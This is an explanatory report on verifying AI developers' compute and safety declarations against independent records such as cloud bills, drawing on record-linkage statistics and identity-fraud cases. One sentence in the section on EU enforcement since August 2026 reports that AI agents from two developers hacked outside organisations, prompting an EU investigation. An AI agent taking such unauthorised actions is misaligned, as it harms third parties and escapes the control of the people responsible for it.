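# Checking AI developers' compute and safety claims against independent records

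## What AI developers declare, and what it takes to check it

Companies that train large AI models report to governments and the public, chiefly on how much computation the training took and how the models performed in safety tests. The European Union and three American states now impose legal duties on such reporting. Most of these reports come from the developer alone, so checking one means comparing it with a second record of the same event. Tax offices similarly compare tax returns with employers' wage records.

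Suppose a developer states that its new model took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. EU law sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a developer has considerably more obligations to the regulator, and the stated figure is ten per cent below it. Several records could show that the figure is false. The cloud company that rented out the chips may have logged more chip-hours than such a run could use. The data centre's electricity meter readings may indicate a longer run, or the developer may have given its investors a higher figure. A record is useful only if it concerns the same training run and is fairly exact. If the true total was 1.05×10²⁵, the developer understated it by about 14 per cent, which an estimate accurate only to within a factor of two could not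 reveal.

The developer in this example is the declarant, the party whose statement is being checked, and its compute figure is the declaration. The cloud log or meter reading is a reference record, which the checker compares with the declaration. Checkers also have to assess correctness and completeness separately. A declaration is correct if what it states is accurate, and complete if it includes everything the developer should have declared. If a developer trains two models above the threshold and accurately reports only one, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

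### Who has to declare what

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in making compute itself reportable. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official edition of the Act as amended to 27 July 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for the cumulative computation used to train a general-purpose model (one able to do many different tasks). The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP because the present one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

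A developer whose model passes the compute threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Under the Commission's text of *Article 52*, the two weeks can start before the model exists, as soon as it becomes known that the training will pass the threshold. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers plan these runs at length and allocate the compute in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before starting the final run of pre-training, the long first stage of training that uses most of the compute.

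The notice must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model has met the requirement. The Act does not require a developer that stayed below to demonstrate that it did, although this is the claim a regulator has most reason to doubt. The developer at 9×10²⁴ sends no notice. Its figure is recorded in the technical documentation that the European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires developers to keep and to give to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) or a national authority on request. Developers who release their models openly under a free licence do not have to keep this documentation unless the model counts as a systemic risk, which depends partly on the same compute figure that the documentation would record.

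artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the required contents, which include the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. The energy figure may not be an independent check on the compute figure, because a developer that does not know its energy use may calculate it from the compute. The two figures would then agree even if both were wrong. For systemic-risk models, the annex also requires evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

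California was the first US state to pass a statute aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow its pattern. These laws use compute mainly to determine which developers they cover. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. The required disclosures concern safety. Covered developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer that publishes no framework in effect declares that it falls outside the law, and it doesn't have to show the calculations behind that claim.

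| Law | Threshold | Main declarations | Maximum fine | In application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks; documentation with compute, training time and energy use | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million | Since 1 January 2026 |
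| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | As in New York, with a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Illinois stands apart by requiring an audit, which the law firm Cooley (2026) called a significant change from self-reported compliance. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements, so the audit may not cover the compute count that brought the developer under the law. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer may also redact trade secrets and security matters from the auditor's report, and the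 attorney general receives the redacted copy. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

Each law treats a false statement differently from an honest mistake. The law firm ZwillGen summarises California's law as forbidding large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their own framework. During the bill's passage, legislators exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has a similar exception and the same fines as New York. The European Commission's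 text of *Article 101* allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, including by anyone who "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to an information request. So a disagreement between two records would rarely settle a case alone, because the regulator would still have to show what the developer knew or ought to have known.

The maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in the three states. For a developer with turnover of 500 million, in euros or dollars, the EU maximum is 15 million, while a first fine in any of the three states is at most 1 million. With turnover of 50 billion, the EU maximum rises to 1.5 billion, but a first state fine is still at most 1 million.

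### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, ask for access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission still describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

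Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the training data summary the Act requires. A company that ignores a request gets a second one before it risks a fine.

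By October the office had a harder case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts pre-release testing beyond the office's reach.

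The enforcement visible so far concerns security, safety practice and copyright. The subjects Virkkunen has named do not include training compute, so it is unclear how the office would handle a doubtful FLOP figure. A lack of staff may also limit what the office can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

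### Wrong figures, missing runs and true answers to other questions

The simplest misreport is a wrong figure, such as when a training run took 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP and the developer reports 9×10²⁴. The checker knows which run to look for, and needs a record of it accurate enough to tell the two numbers apart. Erben and colleagues propose that developers list the length of the training, the number and type of chips, the chips' expected utilization, and the basic design of the model, so that a regulator can recalculate the figure.

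When a developer reports one model and stays silent about another, the omission is harder to find because there is no declaration to start from. Somebody has to start with a list of large data centres or big cloud customers and find out what each of them was doing. Erben and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from checking declared amounts, and they doubt that anyone could solve it fully without new laws or international agreements. They also found it unclear whether the AI Act gives the EU authority to obtain cloud providers' data. The Commission can classify a model that nobody notified it about, once it becomes aware of the model. To help it learn of such models, it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which it announced along with the start of enforcement in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

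People can dispute what a developer should have declared. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer might therefore legally omit a large run that never leads to a product.

A declared figure can also be accurate but incomplete. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that this sum excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from whose outputs V3 had learned. The figure could be accurate as a direct cost, but it was far too low as a measure of what it took to make V3.

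The same thing can happen with the developer that declared 9×10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that figure is correct for the final training run, but the developer used another 2×10²⁴ FLOP on a teacher model of this kind. The total is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The cloud provider's log for the final run would match the declaration, so a checker who looked only at that log would accept the declaration.

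Whether the teacher model belongs in the count depends on definitions, which are loose. The Act's preamble refers to activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and Erben and colleagues found no standard method of measurement across different kinds of model and training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out versions that the developer trained and then dropped. Casper and colleagues want everything in the project counted, including dropped versions, except openly available resources made by others and work done purely to reduce risks to society. The same model could fall on opposite sides of the 10²⁵ threshold under these two rules.

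Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report in which the developer justifies every estimate and exclusion. This would not settle the definition, but readers could see which question the developer had answered. The European Commission can prescribe calculation methods to make documentation "comparable and verifiable". It has also published guidelines on the thresholds. Its *General FAQ* describes these guidelines as not legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

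### Why a developer might report too little or too much

The obvious reason to underreport compute is to stay under a threshold and avoid the evaluations, incident reports and security duties that apply above it. Developers are most tempted to do this when they are close to the threshold, where a small adjustment determines whether those duties apply. To get under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer whose model took 10²⁷ FLOP would have to report a figure a hundred times too small. Erben and colleagues suggest that a model performing unusually well for its reported compute should trigger further investigation.

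Investors and customers may give developers a reason to overstate their compute. More compute generally brings a more capable model and costs more money, so a large figure can be evidence that a company is among the leaders. Exposing an overstatement takes a different kind of reference record, because the checker only has to show that the developer never had the chips or the time, rather than find computing left out of the declaration, as with an understatement. DeepSeek's small figure made the company look efficient, which can also impress investors, so it is not always easy to predict which way a developer will misstate its compute. When a company has told a regulator one thing and its shareholders another, the two declarations are worth comparing, because the same lie would seldom suit both audiences.

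### What counts as a safety claim

Developers also make safety claims, which are more varied than a compute total. Test scores are the ones most like a compute figure. If a developer reports that its model answered 30 per cent of a set of dangerous biology questions, an outside group can check the score by putting the same questions to the same version of the model under the same conditions.

When a developer says its filter stops people from getting help with weapons, the claim covers every request anyone might send. One outside tester who gets through can refute it as stated, while a thousand failed attempts only make it more believable. Somebody with the test set and access to the filter could check a narrower claim, such as "blocks 99 per cent of the requests in our test set".

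Finally, a developer may state only that a test took place. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, and to put these summaries in machine-readable form so that others can verify them more easily. A contract, a dated log or the evaluator's own account can confirm that a test took place, but this doesn't establish whether the test was any good or what the results were.

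Safety claims can be wrong in the same ways as compute figures. A developer can misstate a score, publish some test results and withhold others, or report an accurate score from an earlier version of the model. Omissions are especially hard for outsiders to notice when the developer uses the model only internally. Under California's law, developers confidentially send summaries of their risk assessments for such models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so that office is the only outside body sure to have a declaration it can check against other records.

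## How two records are matched to the same event

A cloud bill can contradict a declared compute figure only if both concern the same training run. Statisticians use the name record linkage for deciding whether two records from different files describe the same person, thing or event. This has to happen before anyone compares the figures. Once a checker has linked a declaration to a bill, the two match if they agree on the fact in question, and mismatch if they don't. (Statisticians often use "match" for the link itself.)

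### Births and marriages in British Columbia

The method began with family records. Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), wanted to follow families over time to study hereditary disease. They had 34,138 records of births in British Columbia in 1955 and 114,471 records of marriages there from 1946 to 1955, but no number that linked a birth to the parents' marriage. Both files held names, initials and birthplaces, but these were unreliable. Among live births, about one linked pair in ten contained a discrepancy such as a misspelt surname.

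Comparing every birth with every marriage would have meant checking nearly four billion pairs. The team compared only pairs with the same phonetic codes for the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name, a shortcut statisticians call blocking. Nearly 80 per cent of the coded surname pairs occurred only once in the marriage file, so few births had to be compared with more than one or two marriages. Blocking missed about 1.6 per cent of the true links because the codes on the two records differed.

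The computer then compared the remaining fields, giving rare values more weight than common ones. It counted for little if both records showed a couple born in British Columbia, but for a lot if both showed a husband born in Switzerland and a wife born in New Zealand, because hardly any other couple would fit. The procedure found about 98.3 per cent of the true links, and 0.7 per cent of the links it made were false. In a sample of 2,174 links, using people's ages as an extra field cut the number of false links caused by a shortage of identifying information from 26 to four.

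Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, turned this approach into a general theory in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Each field has two probabilities. One, m, is the probability that the field agrees when the two records belong together, which is below 1 because records contain errors. The other, u, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records are unrelated. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's total weight, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. Each additional bit of weight doubles the odds that the records belong together.

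Agreement on some fields is much stronger evidence of a match than agreement on others. For English hospital records, *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* set m at 0.9 for both a patient's sex and their National Health Service number, but set u at 0.5 for sex and 0.00001 for the number. Agreement on sex therefore adds 0.8 bits, and agreement on the number adds 16.5.

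Fellegi and Sunter sort the pairs with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person examines the pairs in between, a step called clerical review. The analyst first decides what rates of false links and missed links are acceptable. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, at those rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs for review. In practice, people often set the thresholds by looking at the data. The hospital project team inspected a histogram of weights, tried thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 bits, reviewed the resulting links by hand and settled on 21.5 bits.

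### A training run and a bill

Suppose the developer that declared 9×10²⁴ FLOP also says that it used 10,000 chips, and gives the chip type, the start date and the data centre's region. A regulator holds 500 bills from cloud companies, exactly one of which is for this run. The probabilities below are invented.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
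| Entity (the company named) | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.6 | −4.3 |
| Chip type | 0.98 | 0.40 | +1.3 | −4.9 |
| Start date | 0.80 | 0.03 | +4.7 | −2.3 |
| Region | 0.90 | 0.20 | +2.2 | −3.0 |

If all four fields agree, the total is 13.8 bits, which means that such agreement is about 14,000 times as likely for the right bill as for an unrelated one. But 499 of the 500 bills are wrong, so the odds before any comparison are 1 to 499. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic record linkage*, show how to combine the two numbers with Bayes' theorem, by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Here that gives 13,965/499, or odds of about 28 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. With 50,000 bills on file, the same agreement would give a probability of only 22 per cent. Newcombe and colleagues similarly expected false links to increase in proportion to the size of the marriage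 file.

Suppose the regulator accepts pairs above 13 bits and rejects pairs below 8. If only the region disagrees, the total is 8.6 bits and the probability of a match is 44 per cent, so a person has to review the pair. If only the entity disagrees, the total drops to 3.9 bits and the probability to 3 per cent, so the regulator would reject the correct bill.

### Estimating m and u without known links

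Analysts usually don't know in advance which pairs belong together, so they can't count how often true pairs agree. The coincidence rate u is easier to estimate. Sayers and colleagues explain that because nearly all candidate pairs are unrelated, analysts can estimate u from how common each value is. If 40 per cent of the bills are for the declared type of chip, u for chip type is about 0.40.

The usual way to estimate m is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Winkler (2000) describes in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*. The algorithm starts with guesses for m, u and the share of pairs that are true links, and uses them to calculate the probability that each pair is a true link. It then recalculates m and u, weighting each pair by that probability, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

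For example, if four pairs have link probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the region agrees in the first three, the new m for region is the sum for those three divided by the sum for all four, which is 1.9/2.0, or 0.95. The same calculation with the probabilities of *not* being a link gives a new u of 1.1/2.0, or 0.55. The method works because true pairs tend to agree on several fields at once, while unrelated pairs agree on an occasional field by chance. It can produce a poor solution, so Winkler recommends running it from several starting points and keeping the solution that fits best.

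This method is poorly suited to training runs. Fellegi and Sunter warn that estimates drawn from the files themselves can vary considerably unless the files are large. A regulator might have a few dozen declared runs, while Newcombe's team had more than 100,000 marriages. The regulator would probably have to match some records by hand, with developers who opened their accounts, and count how often each field agreed.

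Errors in m matter most when the two records disagree on a field. If the true m for the entity field is 0.80 rather than 0.95, agreement on it adds only 0.2 bits less, but the penalty for disagreement falls from 4.3 bits to 2.3.

### Keeping the figure under test out of the link

In the invented case, the bill for the run covers 14,000 chips, although the developer declared 10,000. If the run otherwise went as declared, it used 1.26×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The regulator can discover this because it matched the two records on fields other than the chip count.

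If the regulator had used chip count as a fifth field, with m at 0.99 and u at 0.02, the disagreement would have subtracted 6.6 bits and lowered the correct bill's score to 7.2, below the lower threshold. The regulator would have concluded that the bill belonged to some other run and missed the discrepancy.

A false chip count can also lead a reviewer to match the declaration to the wrong bill. Suppose the same developer rented 10,000 chips of the same type in the same region for a different job that began on another date. If chip count is one of the fields compared, that bill scores 12.4 bits, well above the right one. A reviewer who accepted the match would report that the cloud records confirmed the declaration. Without chip count, the wrong bill scores 6.8 bits and the right one 13.8.

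The field being tested must not be used to link the records. Economists follow this rule when they check what people say they earn. *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings* (Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025) compared British survey answers with tax records that the data holders had linked by name, postcode, sex and date of birth. If pay had been one of the linking fields, the people who misreported it most would have been the most likely to go unmatched.

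Blocking, which limits comparison to records that agree on a chosen field, needs the same care. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) points out that traditional blocking on a field assumes the field contains no errors. A regulator that checked a claim of 10,000 chips against only the bills for about that number would miss the matching bill if it listed 14,000.

The rule also covers anything calculated from the field under test. Chip-hours and total price both rise with the number of chips, so neither should be used to link the records if that number is in doubt. A faster chip performs more operations per hour, so the regulator should also leave out chip type if it is testing the whole compute figure. This lowers the agreeing pair to 12.5 bits and 92 per cent, which sends it to review. That is a smaller problem than rejecting the right bill because the developer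 misstated the chip.

Reviewers can break the rule without noticing, since a person deciding a doubtful case will naturally glance at the chip count. Harron, Dibben and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, describe a common arrangement in which one group links the records using only identifying details, and another analyses the linked data without seeing those details. This is meant to protect privacy, but it would also keep the chip count away from whoever decides whether two records match. They note that the analysts can't easily tell how good the links are, so some data-linkage centres send a quality grade with each link.

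### When several fields agree for the same reason

Adding up the weights assumes that fields agree independently of one another, both among true links and among unrelated pairs. A chance match or an error in one field must not make the same thing more likely in another. Sayers and colleagues give the example of postcode, street and county. Two records with the same postcode will probably agree on the other two, so adding all three weights counts much of the same evidence repeatedly.

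Cloud bills are hard to match mainly because one developer's bills resemble each other. A u of 0.02 for entity means that about ten of the 499 wrong bills belong to the same developer as the right one. If all ten are also for the same type of chip in the same region, only the start date can distinguish them from the right bill. The probability that a bill that agrees on every field is the right one then falls from 97 per cent to about 69 per cent.

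Fellegi and Sunter believed their method would tolerate such departures if the files held enough identifying information. Later work that Binette and Steorts review largely bears this out. Models that allowed for dependence were more accurate where the fields were poor at telling records apart, and about equally accurate where the fields were good at it. A developer's own bills are a case of the first kind, so the regulator should estimate u for them separately. (Dependence between the two *records*, as when the developer supplies the information on the bill, is a different problem, which better weights can't fix.)

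### What false links and missed links cost

A false link joins a developer's declaration to a bill for something else. The figures will usually disagree, which casts suspicion on an honest developer, but they may agree by chance and clear a dishonest one. If the correct bill is missed, the declaration goes unchecked.

Research on earnings shows that false links can easily be mistaken for misreporting. Earlier studies assumed the links were perfect and found that low earners overstated their pay and high earners understated it. That pattern almost disappeared when economists allowed for false links. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of the links were false in both Britain and Austria, although Austria used national identifiers. Their British estimates imply that typical true pay was about £18,200 a year, while typical pay in the wrongly linked tax records was only £3,300.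 A typical worker linked to such a record would appear to have overstated their pay more than fivefold.

The same rate of false links could cause most of the mismatches in a check on AI developers. Suppose 3 per cent of 1,000 linked declarations have false links, and 2 per cent of the rest contain a misreported figure. If every false link produces a mismatch, 30 mismatches come from false links and about 19 from misreporting. A regulator should therefore confirm the link, using details it did not use to make it, before asking the developer to explain the figures.

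According to *A General Framework for Regression with Mismatched Data Based on Mixture Modeling* (2023), missed links distort overall results much as refusals distort a survey's. Harron and colleagues report that link rates can be lower for vulnerable or deprived groups, whose records contain more errors. The records of AI developers with the most complicated corporate structures would be the hardest to link, so their claims would be checked the least.

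The right balance between the two errors depends on what the link is for. A link must be nearly certain to justify a fine, but not to justify asking a few questions. In 1968 the statistician Benjamin Tepping proposed that analysts assign a loss to each outcome and take the action with the lowest expected loss. Binette and Steorts show that this is equivalent to moving the thresholds. If missing the right bill is 50 times as bad as reviewing a pair, every pair with a probability above 2 per cent is worth reviewing. A person would then review the bill that dropped to 3 per cent because the entity did not match.

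### Runs, bills and companies

Scandinavian countries give every resident a personal number that the health, tax and school authorities all use, so linking their records produces very few errors. Britain has one number for tax and others for health, and Harron and colleagues note that education records don't reliably include any of them. Training runs are closer to the British case, because the developer has an internal name for the run, the cloud company has an account number, and the regulator may know only the name of the finished model.

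A regulator could require developers to put account and invoice numbers in their declarations. This would make the records easy to link, but it would let the developer choose which bills the regulator looks at, and an undeclared run would still have no number.

The company name on the right bill may differ from the developer's for an innocent reason, because the customer may be a subsidiary or a reseller that bought capacity in bulk. The resulting mismatch in the entity field takes almost 10 bits from the right bill. For subsidiaries, the regulator can use company registers to treat the whole corporate group as one entity before matching starts. A reseller requires a second link, from the reseller's bill to its own customer. If each link independently has a 97 per cent chance of being right, there is a 94 per cent chance that both are right.

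Most linkage methods also assume that each record has at most one partner. The basic Fellegi-Sunter model doesn't enforce this, because it scores every pair separately. In the example with chip count among the fields, the wrong bill had a probability of 91 per cent and the right one 22 per cent. These add up to 113 per cent, which is impossible if only one bill belongs to the run. *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) notes that totals above 100 per cent are common. A standard remedy is to choose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest combined weight and then apply the thresholds.

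Keeping only the best-matching bill would be a mistake for training runs. A run from mid-March to mid-June appears on four monthly bills, and only the first agrees with the declared start date, so a regulator that kept one bill would see a fraction of the chip-hours. The regulator has to group the bills that belong to one rental and then link the run to the group. Even then, the bills and the declared run may cover different periods. British respondents in the earnings study typically reported their latest pay, while the tax records covered a whole year. Bollinger and colleagues had expected this difference to add errors of a particular type, and those errors were about two and a half times as common in Britain as in Austria, where both sources covered a year.

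A developer that rents a cluster for a year may receive bills that cover the final run, failed attempts, small experiments and the training of other models. If the bills show 60 million chip-hours, they are consistent with a declared run of 40 million, but they would be equally consistent if the run had taken 55 million, because they only set an upper limit. To find out how much the run used, the regulator needs records of the individual jobs, which not every provider will have.

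### When the errors are deliberate

Fellegi and Sunter had in mind clerical mistakes, such as people misreporting or omitting a detail and staff miscoding or mistyping it. Their formulas for surnames assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the name. But when a developer misreports to stay below a threshold, the chance of an error depends on the true figure, and the errors may affect several fields at once.

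m is the probability that a field agrees when two records describe the same event. If the regulator estimates m from honest developers, the estimate will be too high for a developer with something to hide. The regulator will then penalise disagreement too heavily and reject the pairs it most needs to examine. Suppose the entity field agrees in 95 per cent of true pairs for honest developers, but in only half for this developer. If the entity disagrees and the other three fields agree, the probability that the bill is the right one is 23 per cent, but the regulator would calculate 3 per cent using the honest rate.

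Nobody will have a reliable m for dishonest developers, because there are few known cases. The regulator can recalculate each doubtful link under several values of m and review any pair that is a plausible match under at least one of them. It can also rely more on fields that the developer would find hard to misstate, such as a start date that outsiders can confirm. Both approaches require more clerical review, which is practical for a few dozen large runs a year but would not have been for 114,471 marriages.

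Unlinked records also deserve more attention from a regulator than statisticians normally give them. Researchers in a health study may leave out patients they can't link and adjust for the loss. But if a declared run has no bill, a regulator needs to find out where the training took place, and a very large bill with no declaration may indicate an undeclared model. Either can be innocent, since a developer with no bill may own its chips, and a customer with a large one may be running a finished model for millions of users.

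## What a match proves when the declarant helped write the other record

In the last section, a cloud bill for 14,000 chips exposed a developer that had declared 10,000, but only because the cloud company had counted the chips itself. If the company had taken the number from the developer, both records would have shown 10,000 and the false figure would have passed. Banks and government offices have worked for longer on the same problem, with applicants who invent a person and then produce records of that person's existence.

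### Whose records count in an identity check

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out three steps for checking that an online applicant is who they claim to be. The checker first collects enough information to single out one person in the population (resolution), then confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate (validation), and finally confirms that the documents belong to the applicant (verification).

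The guidelines cover only people, but the steps carry over to a training run. Resolution corresponds to linkage, which identifies the run. A regulator would validate a cloud bill by establishing that it is genuine and its figures are right, and verify it by establishing that it belongs to the developer and model in question. A genuine bill for somebody else's run would pass validation but fail verification.

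To validate an applicant's details, the checker has to compare them with an authoritative or credible source. An authoritative source is the body that issued the document or number, or one with direct access to that body's information. For a driving licence, this is the state's motor vehicle department. A credible source holds information that it can trace to an authoritative source, or gathers information from several sources and compares it to check that it is accurate, consistent and up to date. Credible sources are also subject to regulation, such as the US law on credit reporting.

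That last kind of credible source is the weak point. Credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's borrowing, gather personal details from many places. Some of those details are what consumers reported about themselves when they applied for jobs or credit, according to *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Several such records can match simply because the same person filled in all the forms.

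### The credit file that a rejected application creates

In synthetic identity fraud, someone combines real and invented details, often including a genuine Social Security number, to create a person who doesn't exist. When this invented person first applies for credit, the lender sends an inquiry to a credit bureau, learns that there is no credit history, and usually rejects the application. But the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains that the inquiry itself leads the bureau to open a file. The next lender to check will find that file, and it will match the application because an earlier application created it.

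The bureau accurately recorded that somebody applied under this name. The mistake comes later, when a lender treats the file as evidence that a person with this name exists.

Bureaus and lenders also generally presume that the first person to establish credit under a number is its rightful holder. The number used in the fraud often belongs to a child, who may learn of it only when applying for a first car or student loan, and then has to prove their identity when the file contradicts them. So the check can accept the false applicant and reject the true one.

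In one case, the applicants wrote much of the record themselves. US prosecutors charged 18 people in 2013 over a scheme that used more than 7,000 invented people and 25,000 credit cards. The group's sham companies sent credit bureaus false payment histories and backdated accounts, so the invented people looked like longstanding customers. The scheme took more than $200 million before the authorities uncovered it. The NIST guidelines recommend checking how long an applicant's phone or email account has existed, which is sensible, but the age of a record is good evidence only if someone other than the applicant supplied the date.

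The Federal Reserve cites an estimate by ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company, that traditional fraud models failed to flag 85 to 95 per cent of the applicants the company had identified as probably synthetic. Losses do not reliably reveal the fraud afterwards either, because a lender that never discovers it will record an ordinary bad debt. Financial institutions reported $182 million of suspicious activity of this kind in 2021, which the GAO considers a likely underestimate for this reason.

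### Going back to the issuer

In 2018 Congress told the Social Security Administration, which issues Social Security numbers, to let lenders check applicants against its records. The service began in June 2020. With the applicant's written consent, a bank sends a name, Social Security number and date of birth, and learns whether the combination matches the agency's records and whether the holder has died. A child's number paired with an invented adult's name doesn't match, however many credit files the invented adult has, because credit applications don't change the agency's records.

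At first the agency answered only yes or no. Ten of the 16 industry participants the GAO interviewed said this limited the service's usefulness, since a "no" could mean fraud, a typing error or a name the agency didn't have on file. Agency officials worried that more detail would help fraudsters adjust an application until it matched. The agency's page on its *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* states that the response now identifies which item failed to match. The Social Security Administration's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement* attributes the change to the audit and strong support from the financial industry.

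The NIST guidelines address the same worry by requiring checkers to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details matched the source. A regulator could likewise ask a developer to explain its figure before disclosing which record contradicts the figure.

The Social Security Administration issues the numbers, but it warns that a match with its records doesn't "conclusively prove" that people are who they claim to be. Someone who has stolen another person's name, number and date of birth will also match, because all three are correct. In NIST's terms, the service validates the details, but the bank still has to verify that they belong to the person who gave them.

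In *Testimony of Dr. David Maimon* (2026), the criminologist told Congress that AI-generated licences and videos now defeat many checks on documents and faces. He recommended relying more on signals "that criminals cannot easily fabricate", such as authoritative data sources and a person's history. Maimon has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for SentiLink, which sells identity checks. Still, the credit-file cases support his main point, that checkers should choose records the applicant could do little to influence.

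### How much a match is worth

The likelihood ratio, which the last section used to weigh a link, can also measure how strongly a match supports a declaration. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines it as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that the declaration is true, and the evidence is that it matches a correctly linked reference record.

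Three probabilities are needed:

- s is the chance that a true declaration matches. It is below 1 because honest records also contain errors.
- f is the chance that a false declaration matches an independent record, by accident or because the record is too imprecise to show the difference.
- c is the chance that a declarant with something to hide can shape the reference record.

A false declaration can match the record in two ways. With probability c, the declarant shapes the record, and the two agree. Otherwise, the declarant has no control over the record, and the two agree only with probability f. A false declaration therefore matches with probability c + (1 − c)f, and the likelihood ratio is s/(c + (1 − c)f).

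Take s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. If the record is fully independent, c is 0 and the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If c is 0.5, a false declaration matches with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the ratio falls to 1.8. If c is 1, every false declaration matches and the ratio is 0.95.

Suppose the regulator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the developer's claim of 9×10²⁴ FLOP is true, which is odds of 4 to 1. A match with an independent record raises the odds to 76 to 1, or about 99 per cent. At c = 0.5, a match raises the probability only to 88 per cent. At c = 1, the probability ends at 79 per cent, slightly below where it started, because dishonest developers always match in this model and honest ones sometimes don't. If honest developers had shaped their records too, they would also match every time, the ratio would be exactly 1, and the regulator would stay at 80 per cent.

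Even a little control lowers the ratio sharply, from 19 to 9.7 when c is only 0.05. A more precise record can't make up for this, because the ratio can never exceed 1/c. If a regulator obtains a record ten times better at exposing false figures, so that f falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the ratio rises from 19 to 190 with full independence, but only from 6.6 to 9.1 at c = 0.1. The same limit applies to DNA evidence, where a one-in-a-billion chance of a coincidental match matters little if the laboratory mixes up one sample in a thousand.

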